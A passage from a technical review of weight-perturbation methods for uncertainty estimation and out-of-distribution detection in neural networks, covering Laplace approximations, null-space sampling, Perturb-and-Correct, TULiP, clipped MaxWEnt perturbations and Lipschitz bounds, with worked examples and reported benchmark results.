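| Laplace, full matrix | 0.10 | 0.10 | 14.3 |
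| Laplace, diagonal only | 0.07 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| Only multiples of x² − x | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The full Laplace approximation nearly solves the problem here, but it is impractical for large networks because the Hessian is too big. With 28 million weights, it has almost 800 trillion entries. The shortcut that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal and treats the weights as independent. This ignores that b and c can change a great deal as long as they change in opposite directions, so most of the disagreement at x = 5 disappears, while the error at x = 1 grows.

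Even the full Laplace approximation changes predictions on the training inputs. Miani and colleagues prove that, in a network that is linear in its weights, the Laplace variance at every training input is positive whenever the rows of J are linearly independent. They argue that this is why averaged predictions from Laplace and similar methods are often less accurate than the original network's, and they expect the shortcuts to be worse.

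Another shortcut, last-layer Laplace, perturbs only the last layer. Jordahn and colleagues tested it, along with a method that fits the noise to the path of the weights during training. They trained 30 networks for each task, covering photographs, film reviews and molecules, and combined up to 20 at a time. For a single network, local noise improved the probability given to correct answers. Among five methods ranked on this measure, the unperturbed network had the worst average rank, 4.6, compared with 3.1 for last-layer Laplace. When 20 networks were combined, the order reversed, with average ranks of 2.2 without noise and 3.4 for last-layer Laplace. Adding local noise to a large ensemble gave slightly better scores on unfamiliar data but often worse ones on familiar data.

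A last-layer method can work without curvature. *WeiPer* (Granz, Heurich and Landgraf) adds to each class's weight vector w a random vector whose length is a fixed fraction of w's length. If the fraction is 0.5 and the last hidden layer's output is z, no class score can change by more than 0.5 · ‖w‖ · ‖z‖. The method averages the highest class probability over many perturbed copies of the weights and combines this average with a measure of how unusual the activations look. The combination gave the best out-of-distribution detection on two of eight image benchmarks.

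### Noise that leaves the training predictions alone

The bottom row of the table is an example of null-space sampling. A perturbation delta is in the null space of J if J · delta = 0, so to first order it changes no training output. In the quadratic, these perturbations are the multiples of x² − x. Miani and colleagues draw Gaussian noise and remove the part outside the null space.

Directly removing the part of the noise that would change the network's predictions on its training data requires inverting a matrix with one row for every output of every training example. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, that matrix is 500,000 by 500,000. The method avoids this inversion by splitting the data into small batches. It removes the part of the noise that would change one batch's predictions, moves on to the next batch, and keeps cycling through them until the noise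 hardly changes.

On the quadratic, each batch is one data point. The condition at x = 0 is that the change in a is 0, and the condition at x = 1 is that the three changes add up to 0. Start with a change of 1 in c alone, or (0, 0, 1):

1. The point at 0 is satisfied. For the point at 1, subtract a third from each entry, which gives (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67).
2. For the point at 0, reset the first entry, which gives (0, −0.33, 0.67).
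3. For the point at 1, subtract a third of the remaining sum from each entry, which gives (−0.11, −0.44, 0.56).

The sequence approaches (0, −0.5, 0.5), which is half of x² − x. For a large network, each cycle takes about as much computation as one training pass over the data.

The guarantee holds for a linearised network, which replaces the output's dependence on the weights with a straight-line approximation. Take f(x) = v · w · x with both weights equal to 1 and one training point at x = 1. Raising v and lowering w by the same amount t moves the weights along a null-space direction, so the linearised output stays at 1. The real output is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², which is 0.99 for t = 0.1 but 0 for t = 1. Null-space noise that is too large can therefore still ruin the real network's fit.

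In Miani and colleagues' experiments, null-space sampling kept the original network's 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while diagonal Laplace lowered it to 87.2%. The gain in detecting unfamiliar images varied widely. For a network trained on pictures of clothing and shown handwritten digits, null-space sampling reached an AUROC of 86.1%, compared with 71.4% for the original network's confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, the AUROC rose only from 87.4% to 88.1%. The gain was largest for a network trained on photographs of faces that excluded bald people. When the unfamiliar images were of bald people, null-space sampling reached 81%, compared with 71% for a deep ensemble and 32% for the network's highest score.

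For networks with many outputs, a version that needs less computation preserves the loss on each training example instead of each output. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 71.6% and raised AUROC from 75.1% to 75.6%. The theory covers data with little noise and leaves noisy data unresolved. If the targets contain errors, a method that preserves the predictions exactly also preserves any errors the network has memorised.

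Another way to keep the network's fit is to leave its weights unchanged. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) replaces each activation function with a random function whose average is the original activation. The network's predictions stay exactly the same, and a single pass gives both the prediction and its uncertainty without sampling.

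### Repairing the next layer

Quint's method, Perturb-and-Correct, allows much larger noise. It perturbs one layer and then refits the next one so that the network behaves as before on known data:

1. Choose a hidden layer and draw 20 random directions in the space of its weights. All the variants share these directions.
2. For each variant, add a random combination of the directions to the layer's weights, with the overall size set by a noise scale.
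3. Run a calibration set, taken from the training data, through the perturbed layer and record its activations.
4. Refit the weights and biases of the next linear layer by least squares, so that it turns the perturbed activations into the outputs it gave before the perturbation. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
5. Leave the rest of the network unchanged, and average the variants' predictions.

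Step 4 uses no labels, because its targets are the network's own internal values. Each variant can also use its own random subset of the calibration set, which makes the variants differ more. To perturb several layers, the method goes through them in order and repairs after each one.

A network with one hidden unit illustrates the repair. The network computes ReLU(x + 1) − 1, which equals x for x above −1 and stays at −1 below that, and the calibration inputs are 0 and 1. Changing the unit's incoming weight from 1 to 2 makes its activation ReLU(2x + 1), which is 1 and 3 at the calibration inputs. The outputs there should still be 0 and 1, so the refitted next layer halves the activation and subtracts 0.5.

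| Input x | Original | Perturbed | Perturbed and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The repair restores the fit, and the networks now disagree at −3 but not at 100, so distance from the data is not enough to cause disagreement. The repair still works at 100 because the hidden unit is on there, as it is at every calibration input. It does not work at −3, where the unit is off.

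### The residual that the repair leaves

Quint derives an exact formula for the change r that remains in the refitted layer's output at an input x:

r(x) = W · [Δh(x) − Σ αᵢ Δh(xᵢ)].

W is the next layer's original weight matrix, Δh(x) is the change that the perturbation causes in the activations at x, and the xᵢ are the calibration inputs. The coefficients αᵢ come from the least-squares fit. Without the penalty, they reproduce the perturbed activations at x as a combination of those at the calibration inputs, usually with a constant 1 included for the bias. If the same combination also reproduces the change in the activations, the repair is perfect at x.

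In the example, the activation changes by 0 at the first calibration input and by 1 at the second. At x = 100, the perturbed activation is 201, which equals −99 · 1 + 100 · 3. The same combination of the changes is −99 · 0 + 100 · 1 = 100, which is the change at x = 100, so the remainder r is 0. At x = −3, the perturbed activation is 0, which equals 1.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 3. The same combination of the changes is 1.5 · 0 − 0.5 · 1 = −0.5, but the activation there didn't change, so r = 0.5. This is the difference between −0.5 and −1 in the table.

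The formula implies that the residual is at most ‖W‖, with the biases included, times the sum of two terms. The first is the size of the change at x, and the second is the total size of the changes on the calibration set times the square root of the leverage of x. Leverage measures how far the perturbed activations at x lie outside the range that the calibration data cover. In the example, the bound at x = 100 is about 340 while the residual is 0, so high leverage allows disagreement but doesn't always cause it.

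In networks that predict the motion of simulated robots, the formula matched the actual residual to about 13 digits. A linear approximation, like the one behind null-space sampling, was accurate only for perturbations 30 to 300 times smaller than those the method used. The repair therefore works for perturbations far too large for a linear approximation to preserve the fit.

### Results with and without the repair

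For ImageNet, Quint perturbed the first half of the last feedforward block of ViT-B/16, a transformer with 86.6 million weights. The repair used 32,768 training images. Quint chose the largest noise that lowered accuracy on familiar images by at most half a percentage point. This noise had twice the Euclidean norm of the layer's own weights. The ensembles had 20 variants.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
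|---|---|---|---|
| Original network's confidence | 81.068% | 73.52 | 86.04 |
| Noise without repair | 80.619% | 72.53 | 84.40 |
| Noise with repair | 80.830% | 76.49 | 87.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.068% | 78.82 | 92.55 |

Without the repair, the noise made both accuracy and detection worse than using the original network alone. The repair improved detection by about 4 points on near images and 3.5 on far ones compared with the same noise unrepaired, and it halved the loss in accuracy.

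The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those typical of each class, did better still and doesn't alter the predictions. It works best in directions where familiar images hardly vary. Perturb-and-Correct responds weakly there, with 4.7% of its response in the 96 least variable directions and 26.7% in the 96 most variable. However, the variants' averaged probabilities were better calibrated than the original network's.

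The fit worsens if the noise is too large. On ImageNet, the ensemble met the half-point limit when the noise was 2 times the size of the weights, but not when it was 2.125 times. Accuracy declined gradually after that, and at 4 times it was down by 0.96 points with the repair and 10.75 without it. A looser limit of one point allowed noise of 3 times the weights and raised AUROC to 77.27 and 88.06, so the repair eases the trade-off between fit and detection without removing it. Quint had seen detection results at several noise scales before choosing this procedure, so the ImageNet scores are slightly less independent than they look.

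On CIFAR-10, 50 variants of a ResNet-18 perturbed at a noise scale of 25 were 95.6% accurate and detected near out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of 91.55 and far ones with 95.09. A deep ensemble of five networks was more accurate, at 96.6%, but detected these images slightly less well, at 91.10 and 94.63. The accuracy of Perturb-and-Correct dropped abruptly to about 35% at a scale of 50, and to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, at 100. The least-squares refit was also unstable without its penalty.

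The repair doesn't always improve detection. With DistilBERT, a language model trained to sort banking questions, it cut the loss on familiar questions from 1.079 to 0.301 and raised AUROC for the nearest unfamiliar questions from 88.5 to 90.7, but it lowered AUROC for the most distant ones from 98.9 to 98.1. For both groups of unfamiliar questions, a score computed from the unperturbed network's outputs had a higher AUROC than the scores with or without the repair.

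### Simulated robots, and the failure on Humanoid

The robot experiments test extrapolation more directly, because they are regression tasks. Quint trained networks to predict the next state of 11 simulated robots from recordings of skilled movement, then tested them on states reached by random actions. Among six methods, including deep ensembles and Laplace, Perturb-and-Correct had the highest AUROC on 9 of the 11 robots. Its prediction error on familiar movement was lower than a deep ensemble's on the four-legged Ant (0.289 against 0.601) but higher on the one-legged Hopper (0.219 against 0.167).

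In a study with 27 random seeds, AUROC for random movement was 99.8% on Ant and 98.0% on Hopper, but 34.3% on Humanoid, a robot with a human-like body. A value below 50% means the variants disagreed more on familiar movement than on unfamiliar movement. On Humanoid, the score fell as the movement became less familiar, from 57.0% for nearly skilled movement to 52.2% and then 34.3% for random movement.

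The main comparison, with 10 seeds, gives 83.7% for the same robot. Quint attributes the difference to separate runs and different ways of combining results, and warns against comparing the two figures directly. A user with only familiar data couldn't tell in advance which result to expect. The example at x = 100 suggests one way the method can fail, because the repair can keep cancelling the perturbation far from the data.

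### Small noise, rescaled afterwards

TULiP keeps the noise small and adjusts the size of the disagreement at the output. In *TULiP*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask how much the final output at a new input would differ if someone had slightly altered the network's function partway through training and then let training continue. Under several assumptions, they prove an upper limit on this difference that grows with the distance between the new input and the nearest training example, measured between their gradients with respect to the weights. The main assumptions are that the network behaves linearly in its weights during training and that the altered and unaltered networks both end up fitting the training data almost perfectly.

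The method estimates this limit without the training data, by perturbing the finished network. For an input z:

1. Make 10 copies of the network, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to every weight, and compute each copy's output.
2. Let T be the average squared distance between the copies' outputs and the original output.
3. Make the ordinary weights 4% larger, and let D be the size of the resulting change in the output, times the square root of the number of outputs.
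4. Compute the estimated uncertainty S = J² · (T + T₀ − 1.25 · D), where T₀ is the average of T on familiar validation images and J is a constant fitted to those images.
5. Let γ = √(S/T), or 0 if S is negative.
6. Replace each copy's output with (1 − γ) · original + γ · copy.
7. Turn the mixed outputs into probabilities, average them, and use the entropy of the average, a measure of how evenly it is spread over the classes, as the uncertainty score.

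Suppose the original score for a class is 5, one copy gives 5.2, and T is 0.04. If S is 0.01, then γ is 0.5 and the mixed score is 5.1. If S is 0.36, then γ is 3 and the mixed score is −2 · 5 + 3 · 5.2 = 5.6. When γ is above 1, the mixed score is farther from the original than the copy's score is. The average squared distance from the original output is always γ² · T = S, so the spread of the variants depends on the estimated uncertainty, not on the strength of the raw noise.

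The fit depends on J, because a large J spreads the outputs on familiar images too. Zhang and colleagues choose the J that maximizes the probability of the correct labels on the validation images. For detection, they multiply this J by a factor between 1 and 2, since a wider spread sometimes works better.

They tested the method on the OpenOOD benchmark, comparing it with the entropy of the unperturbed network's prediction and with ReAct, Sun and colleagues' activation clipping method. Each cell gives AUROC for near and far images.

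| Training data | Entropy alone | ReAct | TULiP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.12 / 90.84 | 87.11 / 90.42 | 89.36 / 92.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.63 / 78.14 | 80.77 / 80.39 | 80.81 / 78.75 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.55 / 90.52 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 83.84 / 91.05 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.55 / 86.21 | 77.38 / 93.67 | 78.38 / 88.85 |

TULiP improved on plain entropy in every case, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. It was one of the two best methods on near images for CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet sets, but ReAct was clearly better on far images for three of the four training sets.

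TULiP's advantage is consistency across networks. ASH, a method that removes part of the activations in a late layer, had the best far score on ImageNet-1K, 95.74, but fell to 29.91 on a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe. TULiP scored 74.35 on that network, still below the 76.47 from using the highest class score. On ViT-B/16, TULiP reached 72.96 and 87.42, against 68.30 and 83.54 for the highest class score. Perturb-and-Correct scored higher on the same architecture, 76.49 and 87.89, but it used thousands of training images for the repair, whereas TULiP needs only a small validation set.

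## What does clipping the sampled perturbations do to extrapolation and to fit?

Clipping a perturbation limits how far the outputs of a perturbed network can move from those of the original, both near the training data and far from it. When the noise on each weight is independent, clipping acts like a lower noise level, so the perturbed networks fit the data better and disagree less. When the noise is chosen to leave the training predictions unchanged, clipping individual entries changes those predictions and worsens the fit. Scaling the whole perturbation by one factor avoids this. The best direct evidence comes from *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023), which clipped perturbations at test time. Clipping restored the fit on familiar data, but the paper did not use it for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

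### How far a clipped perturbation can move the output

Let W be a trained weight matrix with m rows and n columns, and let D be the perturbation after clipping, so that every entry of D lies between −c and c. The spectral norm of D is at most c√(mn), as it is for any clipped matrix, and therefore

‖W + D‖ ≤ ‖W‖ + c√(mn).

Now take a ReLU network without biases. Let h be the vector that enters a layer in the original network and h′ the vector that enters it in the variant. Before the ReLU, the layer's output changes by

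(W + D)h′ − Wh = W(h′ − h) + Dh′.

The first term is the change from earlier layers, which W can stretch by at most ‖W‖. The second is new, and its length is at most c√(mn) · ‖h′‖. ReLU never enlarges a difference. The change at the input is zero, and adding up the two terms layer by layer gives

‖f′(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ S(c) · ‖x‖,

where S(c) is the product of all the (‖W‖ + c√(mn)) minus the product of all the ‖W‖. S is 0 at c = 0 and rises with c.

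The table gives S for three 512 by 512 layers, each with a spectral norm of 1. The last column replaces c√(mn) with the typical norm of independent Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is c before clipping.

| Threshold c | Guaranteed limit on each layer's added norm | S from the guarantee | S from the typical norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.051 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.51 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
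| 0.01 | 5.1 | 228 | 1.3 |

The norm of the original network's output can't exceed that of its input here, so the guarantee at c = 0.001 allows a change 2.5 times as large as the largest possible output. Random noise changes the output by far less than that.

The limit on drift grows in proportion to the length of x, so clipping makes the possible drift grow more slowly but doesn't stop it. Length is measured from the origin, not from the nearest training point, so the output at a training input of length 10 can drift ten times as far as at one of length 1. The same threshold limits both the error on known data and the disagreement on new data. Biases add a constant term to the bound but don't change its slope.

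Distance from the training data alone still doesn't make a variant disagree with the original. If the network has no biases, a variant that matches the original at a training input also matches it at ten times that input, because both outputs grow tenfold.

### Independent noise only gets smaller

If every entry of delta is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, clipping at σ changes 32% of the entries and leaves 52% of the variance. Clipping at 2σ changes 4.6% of the entries and leaves 92% of the variance.

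In a model that is linear in its weights, the output change at x is the dot product delta · x, and its variance is the variance of one entry of delta times ‖x‖². Clipping therefore multiplies the output variance by the same factor at every input. In the quadratic a + bx + cx² with σ = 1, clipping at σ lowers the output's standard deviation from 1 to 0.72 at the training point x = 0 and from 25.5 to 18.3 at x = 5. Unclipped noise with σ = 0.72 would give the same standard deviations at both points.

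So clipping independent noise gives no better tradeoff between fit and disagreement than choosing a smaller σ, but it does put a hard limit on how far the output can move. In the quadratic, clipping at 1 means that no draw can move the output at x = 5 by more than 1 + 5 + 25 = 31, whereas unclipped Gaussian noise can move it by any amount. The limit would matter more with heavy-tailed noise, where a few entries can be enormous.

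### Noise that preserves the fit loses that property

In a linear model with two weights and one training input, (1, 2), the perturbation delta = (2, −1) changes the training output by 2 · 1 − 1 · 2 = 0. At the new input (3, 0), it changes the output by 6. Null-space sampling draws only perturbations like this one, which do not change the training predictions.

Clipping at 1 turns delta from (2, −1) into (1, −1). The change at (3, 0) falls from 6 to 3, as intended, but the training output now changes by 1 − 2 = −1. Before clipping, the contributions of the two entries to the training output cancelled, and clipping shrank only the first. Halving delta instead gives (1, −0.5), which also reduces the change at (3, 0) to 3 but leaves the training output unchanged.

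| Threshold c | Clipped delta | Change at (1, 2) | Change at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, −1) | 0 | 6 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, −1) | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | −1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Clipping harms the fit most at intermediate thresholds. A high threshold clips nothing, and a very low one leaves too little perturbation to do much harm. Lowering the threshold step by step may therefore worsen the fit before improving it.

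In a network with many weights, we can estimate how much clipping damages the fit. Clipping Gaussian entries turns delta into a · delta + r, where a is the share of entries that clipping leaves unchanged and r is a remainder uncorrelated with delta. The part a · delta still changes no training prediction, because scaling delta keeps it in the null space. The remainder need not be in the null space, and if the entries of delta are only weakly correlated with each other, it behaves almost like independent noise.

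| Threshold | Entries cut | Variance kept | a | Standard deviation of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 62% | 19% | 0.38 | 0.20σ |
| 1σ | 32% | 52% | 0.68 | 0.22σ |
| 2σ | 4.6% | 92% | 0.95 | 0.10σ |
| 3σ | 0.3% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 0.02σ |

Clipping at σ keeps 68% of the useful disagreement and introduces training errors about 22% as large as plain noise of the original size would cause. Multiplying delta by 0.68 would keep the same amount without these errors. Clipping at 3σ does negligible harm but also barely limits extrapolation.

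These figures hold to first order. In a real network, null-space noise already causes an error that grows roughly with the square of its size. Halving the perturbation cuts that error to about a quarter but only halves the first-order disagreement elsewhere, which is another reason to shrink perturbations rather than clip them.

### Other ways to limit the same perturbation

Suppose the trained weights are (1, 1), so the original output is 3 at both inputs. In the table, each method is set so that the output can change by 3 at (3, 0).

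| Method | Setting | New weights | Change at (1, 2) | Change at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | | (3, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| Clip the entries of delta | c = 1 | (2, 0) | −1 | 3 |
| Shrink all of delta | by half | (2, 0.5) | 0 | 3 |
| Clip delta and repair the fit, repeatedly | c = 1 | (2, 0.5) | 0 | 3 |
| Clip the final weights | at 2 | (2, 0) | −1 | 3 |
| Clip the change in output | at 3 | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 |

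Shrinking delta until every entry is below c works poorly in large networks. Among a million Gaussian entries, the largest is typically about 4.9σ. Bringing it down to σ means dividing every entry by 4.9, which leaves 4% of the variance, whereas clipping at σ leaves 52%. It is better to shrink delta until its spectral norm is small enough, because the bound uses that norm. This gives an exact limit on the layer, keeps the perturbation's direction and doesn't depend on a single outlier.

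Correcting the delta after clipping restores the fit but undoes some of the clipping. In the example, the clipped delta is (1, −1). The smallest correction that returns the training change to 0 gives (1.2, −0.6), whose first entry is above the threshold again. Alternating between clipping and correcting leads to (1, −0.5), which satisfies both conditions. The alternation always converges because the box of allowed entries and the null space are both convex and both contain zero. Perturb-and-Correct, which refits the next layer after perturbing one, could also repair clipped noise in a deep network. The refitted weights would need their own limit, because the threshold on the perturbed layer doesn't restrict them.

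Clipping the final weights, rather than just the added perturbation, bounds the variant's Lipschitz constant directly. But the threshold has to be at least as large as the largest trained weight in absolute value, or clipping alters the network even when delta is zero. If the largest weight in a 512 by 512 layer is 0.3, the lowest safe threshold only guarantees a spectral norm below 154. The limit is also asymmetric, since a weight already at 0.3 can't rise but can fall by 0.6.

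Clipping the change in output means running the original network as well and moving each variant's output back to within a distance d of the original's. This can never increase the training error that the perturbation caused. With a single output, the result is also never steeper than the steeper of the two networks, because at every input it follows either the variant or the original shifted by d. The drawback is that the change saturates at d, so moderately strange and extremely strange inputs get the same disagreement. At (30, 0), for example, the unlimited change is 60 and halving delta leaves 30, but this method leaves only 3.

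### Clipping at test time in MaxWEnt

De Mathelin and colleagues applied clipping to Maximum Weight Entropy (MaxWEnt), a method that starts from a trained network and centres the noise on its weights. Further training sets a separate noise scale φ for each weight by minimising the noisy network's average training loss minus a reward for entropy, which grows as the noise spreads out. The scales therefore rise until the damage to the fit outweighs the reward. In a linear model, the best scale for a weight is √λ/a, where λ is the strength of the reward and a is the typical size of the weight's input. Weights on inputs that are usually near zero in the training data get the most noise, so an unfamiliar input that activates them produces strong disagreement among the sampled networks.

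A single clipping threshold affects such noise unevenly. Suppose two inputs have typical sizes of 1 and 0.01 on the training data, and λ is 0.01. The noise scales for their weights are then 0.1 and 10, and the noise on each weight adds 0.01 to the average squared training error. De Mathelin and colleagues drew uniform noise, which here reaches ±0.17 and ±17. Clipping at 1 leaves the first weight's noise unchanged but limits the second's to ±1.

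| Treatment | Added training error | Standard deviation at input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 10 |
| Clip at 1 | 0.0101 | 0.99 |
| Shrink both to 71% | 0.0101 | 7.1 |
| Shrink both to 10% | 0.0002 | 1.0 |

Clipping the sampled perturbations removes nine-tenths of the disagreement but only half of the training error, because the entries it cuts matter least to the fit. This makes clipping poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, which relies on that disagreement. For limiting extrapolation, shrinking the perturbations gives the same disagreement as clipping with about a fiftieth of the training error.

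The stronger version of the method, MaxWEnt-SVD, avoids the problem of broken cancellations. For each layer, it finds the principal directions of the training activations by singular value decomposition. It then draws noise independently along those directions and clips it before rotating it back into ordinary weights. In a linear model, the average squared change on the training data is the sum over directions of s² · (φz)², where s is the typical size of the data in that direction and φz is the noise there. Clipping shrinks each φz or leaves it unchanged, so it cannot raise this sum.

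In the two-weight example, the principal directions are (1, 2) and (2, −1), each rescaled to length one. The perturbation (2, −1) has a component of 0 along the first and 2.24 along the second. Clipping these components at 1 gives 0 and 1, and rotating back gives (0.89, −0.45). The output change is still 0 on the training data, and it is 2.68 at (3, 0). The bound c√(mn) on the layer's norm still holds because a rotation preserves the sum of squared entries, though single weights can now move by more than c. In a deep network, this method only approximately preserves the training outputs, since perturbing one layer changes the activations that reach the next.

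De Mathelin and colleagues introduced the clipping for users who believe that the true function is smooth. On a one-dimensional regression with 100 training points in two clusters, unclipped MaxWEnt-SVD gave uncertainty bands that became very wide almost as soon as the input left the data. They argue that this is correct if nothing more is known, because some network fits the points and takes extreme values just beyond them. As the threshold rose from zero, the bands changed gradually from those of the ordinary network to the unclipped ones. They compare their clipping with the Wasserstein GAN's, which they describe as imposing a Lipschitz constant of 1. Clipping only ensures that the constant is finite, and here the bound also depends on the norms of the trained weights, so the threshold is better understood as an adjustable setting whose value does not correspond to a particular Lipschitz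 constant.

### What clipping did to the fit

De Mathelin and colleagues tested clipping on eight standard regression datasets, including yacht resistance, concrete strength and wine quality. They split each dataset along its main direction of variation. In one setup they trained on the middle half and treated both ends as unfamiliar, which tests extrapolation. In the other they trained on the ends and treated the middle as unfamiliar. They chose the clipping threshold for each case from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and no clipping, using the loss on held-out familiar data.

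The table shows scores on familiar test data in the extrapolation setup, averaged over the datasets. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which can be negative and is lower when the network gives the correct value a higher probability density. Coverage is the share of true values inside the predicted 95% intervals, and interval widths are relative to the deep ensemble's.

| Method | Loss | Coverage | Interval width |
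|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, five networks | −0.69 | 61% | 1.00 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, one network, unclipped | −0.33 | 75% | over 50 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, one network, clipped | −0.71 | 68% | 1.19 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, five networks, unclipped | −0.04 | 82% | over 50 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, five networks, clipped | −0.71 | 64% | 1.12 |

Clipping repaired the loss and shrank extremely wide intervals to a normal size. Coverage fell from 82% to 64%, further from the 95% target, although De Mathelin and colleagues count it as improved. The clipped intervals are about as overconfident as the ensemble's. Rescaling the intervals afterwards on held-out data raised coverage to 90% at about the same width as the ensemble's, so the overconfidence is easy to correct.

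The clipped scores are so close to the ensemble's that the chosen thresholds may often have been near zero. A threshold of 0 removes the perturbations, leaving an ordinary ensemble of five networks. The paper reports averages over the datasets but not the threshold chosen for each, so it doesn't show how much perturbation remained after clipping.

Clipping helped less without the SVD rotation. When the networks trained on the two ends of the data, five clipped networks with plain MaxWEnt reached a loss of −0.28, against −0.45 for both the deep ensemble and the clipped SVD version. This is odd, since a threshold of 0 was available and should have matched the ensemble if the underlying networks were equally good. The reason may be the published formula, which replaces each φz with min(φz, C) and so caps large positive changes but leaves large negative ones unchanged. MaxWEnt's *1D Regression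 Example*, a tutorial for the method's software, prints the same formula but explains that a threshold of 0 reproduces the base network, which is true only if clipping cuts both sides. The two-sided version is the better choice for repeating the experiment, also because capping only the positive side of Gaussian noise at σ would shift the average perturbation to −0.08σ.

### What less noise did to detection

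De Mathelin and colleagues computed every detection score on real data without clipping. Their five-network SVD version averaged 92.7% AUROC in the extrapolation setup, compared with 75.9% for the deep ensemble. They recommend running the model twice, once unclipped to decide whether an input is familiar and once clipped to predict its value. By default, the software likewise uses a threshold of 0 for the mean prediction and 50 unclipped samples for the standard deviation.

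Two of their other experiments limited the noise in other ways and did measure detection. The first used networks with the SVD directions and replaced the entropy reward with a penalty that pulls the noise scales towards a preset variance. It compared a variance of 0.1 with one of 10 billion, which hardly restricts the scales.

| Setup | Noise limit | AUROC | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | tight | 79.5% | −0.649 |
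| Extrapolation | almost none | 84.3% | −0.620 |
| Interpolation | tight | 65.6% | −0.409 |
| Interpolation | almost none | 78.3% | −0.371 |

The tight limit improved the loss by 0.03 to 0.04 but lowered AUROC by 5 to 13 points. The direction of the effect agrees with the derivation for independent noise. But the penalty acts while the scales are still adjusting, so a threshold applied afterwards may have an effect of a different size.

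The second experiment varied λ on a task of counting vehicles in traffic camera photographs, with images from other cameras as the unfamiliar data. Raising λ from 0.1 to 100 raised AUROC from 53% to 97%, while validation loss rose only from 1.11 to 1.12. At λ = 1,000, training became unstable and AUROC fell to 61%. Well-shaped noise can therefore greatly increase disagreement while barely worsening fit, and limiting the noise would have given up that gain for no benefit.

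### Intervals and bounded regions for sampling

Another approach gives each weight its own range in advance. Singh and Mishra (2021), in *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection*, put an interval around every weight of a trained classifier and adjusted its width by training on familiar data, keeping the original weights fixed. Their loss rewards correct predictions and wider intervals, and penalises disagreement between perturbed copies of the classifier on familiar images.

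They also tried hand-set noise on a small network for handwritten digits. With noise drawn from N(0, 1), accuracy fell from about 98% to about 10%, which is chance level. With N(0, 0.01), the network stayed accurate, but at a cut-off that accepted 95% of digits, it also accepted about 55% of clothing pictures. This was worse than using the plain network's confidence without noise, which accepted 27.5%. Learned intervals lowered the false positive rate to 12.5% and kept accuracy at 98.49%, compared with 98.53% before.

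Accuracy also changed little on the larger networks. It moved by at most a quarter of a percentage point on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and fell from 95.9% to 94.4% on a network for house numbers. Detection improved less on hard cases. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and shown CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with different classes, the false positive rate fell from 70.7% to 64.4%.

Singh and Mishra define each interval as three standard deviations on either side of the mean but draw from an ordinary Gaussian, so the intervals don't bound the sampled weights. About 0.3% of the draws fall outside, which is 2,700 weights per copy in a network with a million weights. Clipping these weights to the interval would keep 99.5% of the variance, so the results would probably hardly change. The improvement comes from fitting the width of each interval to the data.

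*Mixtures of Locally Bounded Langevin Dynamics for Bayesian Model Averaging* (Zepf, Dawood and colleagues, 2026) limits the region that the sampler may visit, because high-dimensional noise rarely lands near its centre. A Gaussian is densest there, but with a million weights and a standard deviation of 0.01, nearly every draw lies about 10 away from the trained weights. Clipping each weight's perturbation at one standard deviation would only reduce that distance to 7.2.

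Langevin dynamics moves the weights in small steps, each combining a move towards lower loss with random noise. Zepf and colleagues add a boundary that reflects the weights back whenever a step would cross it. The sampler then keeps moving and can settle wherever the fit is good inside the region. Clipping at σ instead leaves 32% of the entries exactly on the limit and does not depend on the loss. Zepf and colleagues demonstrate their method by ranking altered handwritten digits by how unfamiliar they are. The demonstration supports bounded sampling as a way to keep variants near a good fit, but it does not test the clipping of finished draws. The sampler also needs many loss gradients, while clipping needs none.

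### Smoother networks agree more

A limit on the Lipschitz constant also reduces disagreement between networks with unrelated weights. If two networks with constant K agree at a training point, each output can change by at most Kd at distance d from it, so the two outputs there differ by at most 2Kd. De Mathelin and colleagues use the same reasoning when they describe clipping as shrinking the set of candidate functions, which lowers the estimated uncertainty but may exclude the true function.

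Experiments on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, suggest the same. An ensemble resists attack better when its members make different mistakes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2024), in *LOTOS*, found that lowering the Lipschitz constant made each network more robust but also made adversarial examples transfer more often, meaning that an example that fooled one member of an ensemble was more likely to fool the others. The ensemble therefore lost part of the benefit of smoothness. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, calls Lipschitz continuity a double-edged sword for ensembles.

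LOTOS adds a training term that makes the most-stretched directions of matching layers orthogonal across the networks in an ensemble. The networks can then be smooth without being sensitive to the same changes. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points under black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the networks.

These networks were trained separately under the limit, whereas perturbed variants of one network share the same centre and start out far more alike. Transfer also measures agreement on images very close to the data, so it may not predict how much a limit reduces disagreement on inputs far away, where the bound 2Kd is much larger.
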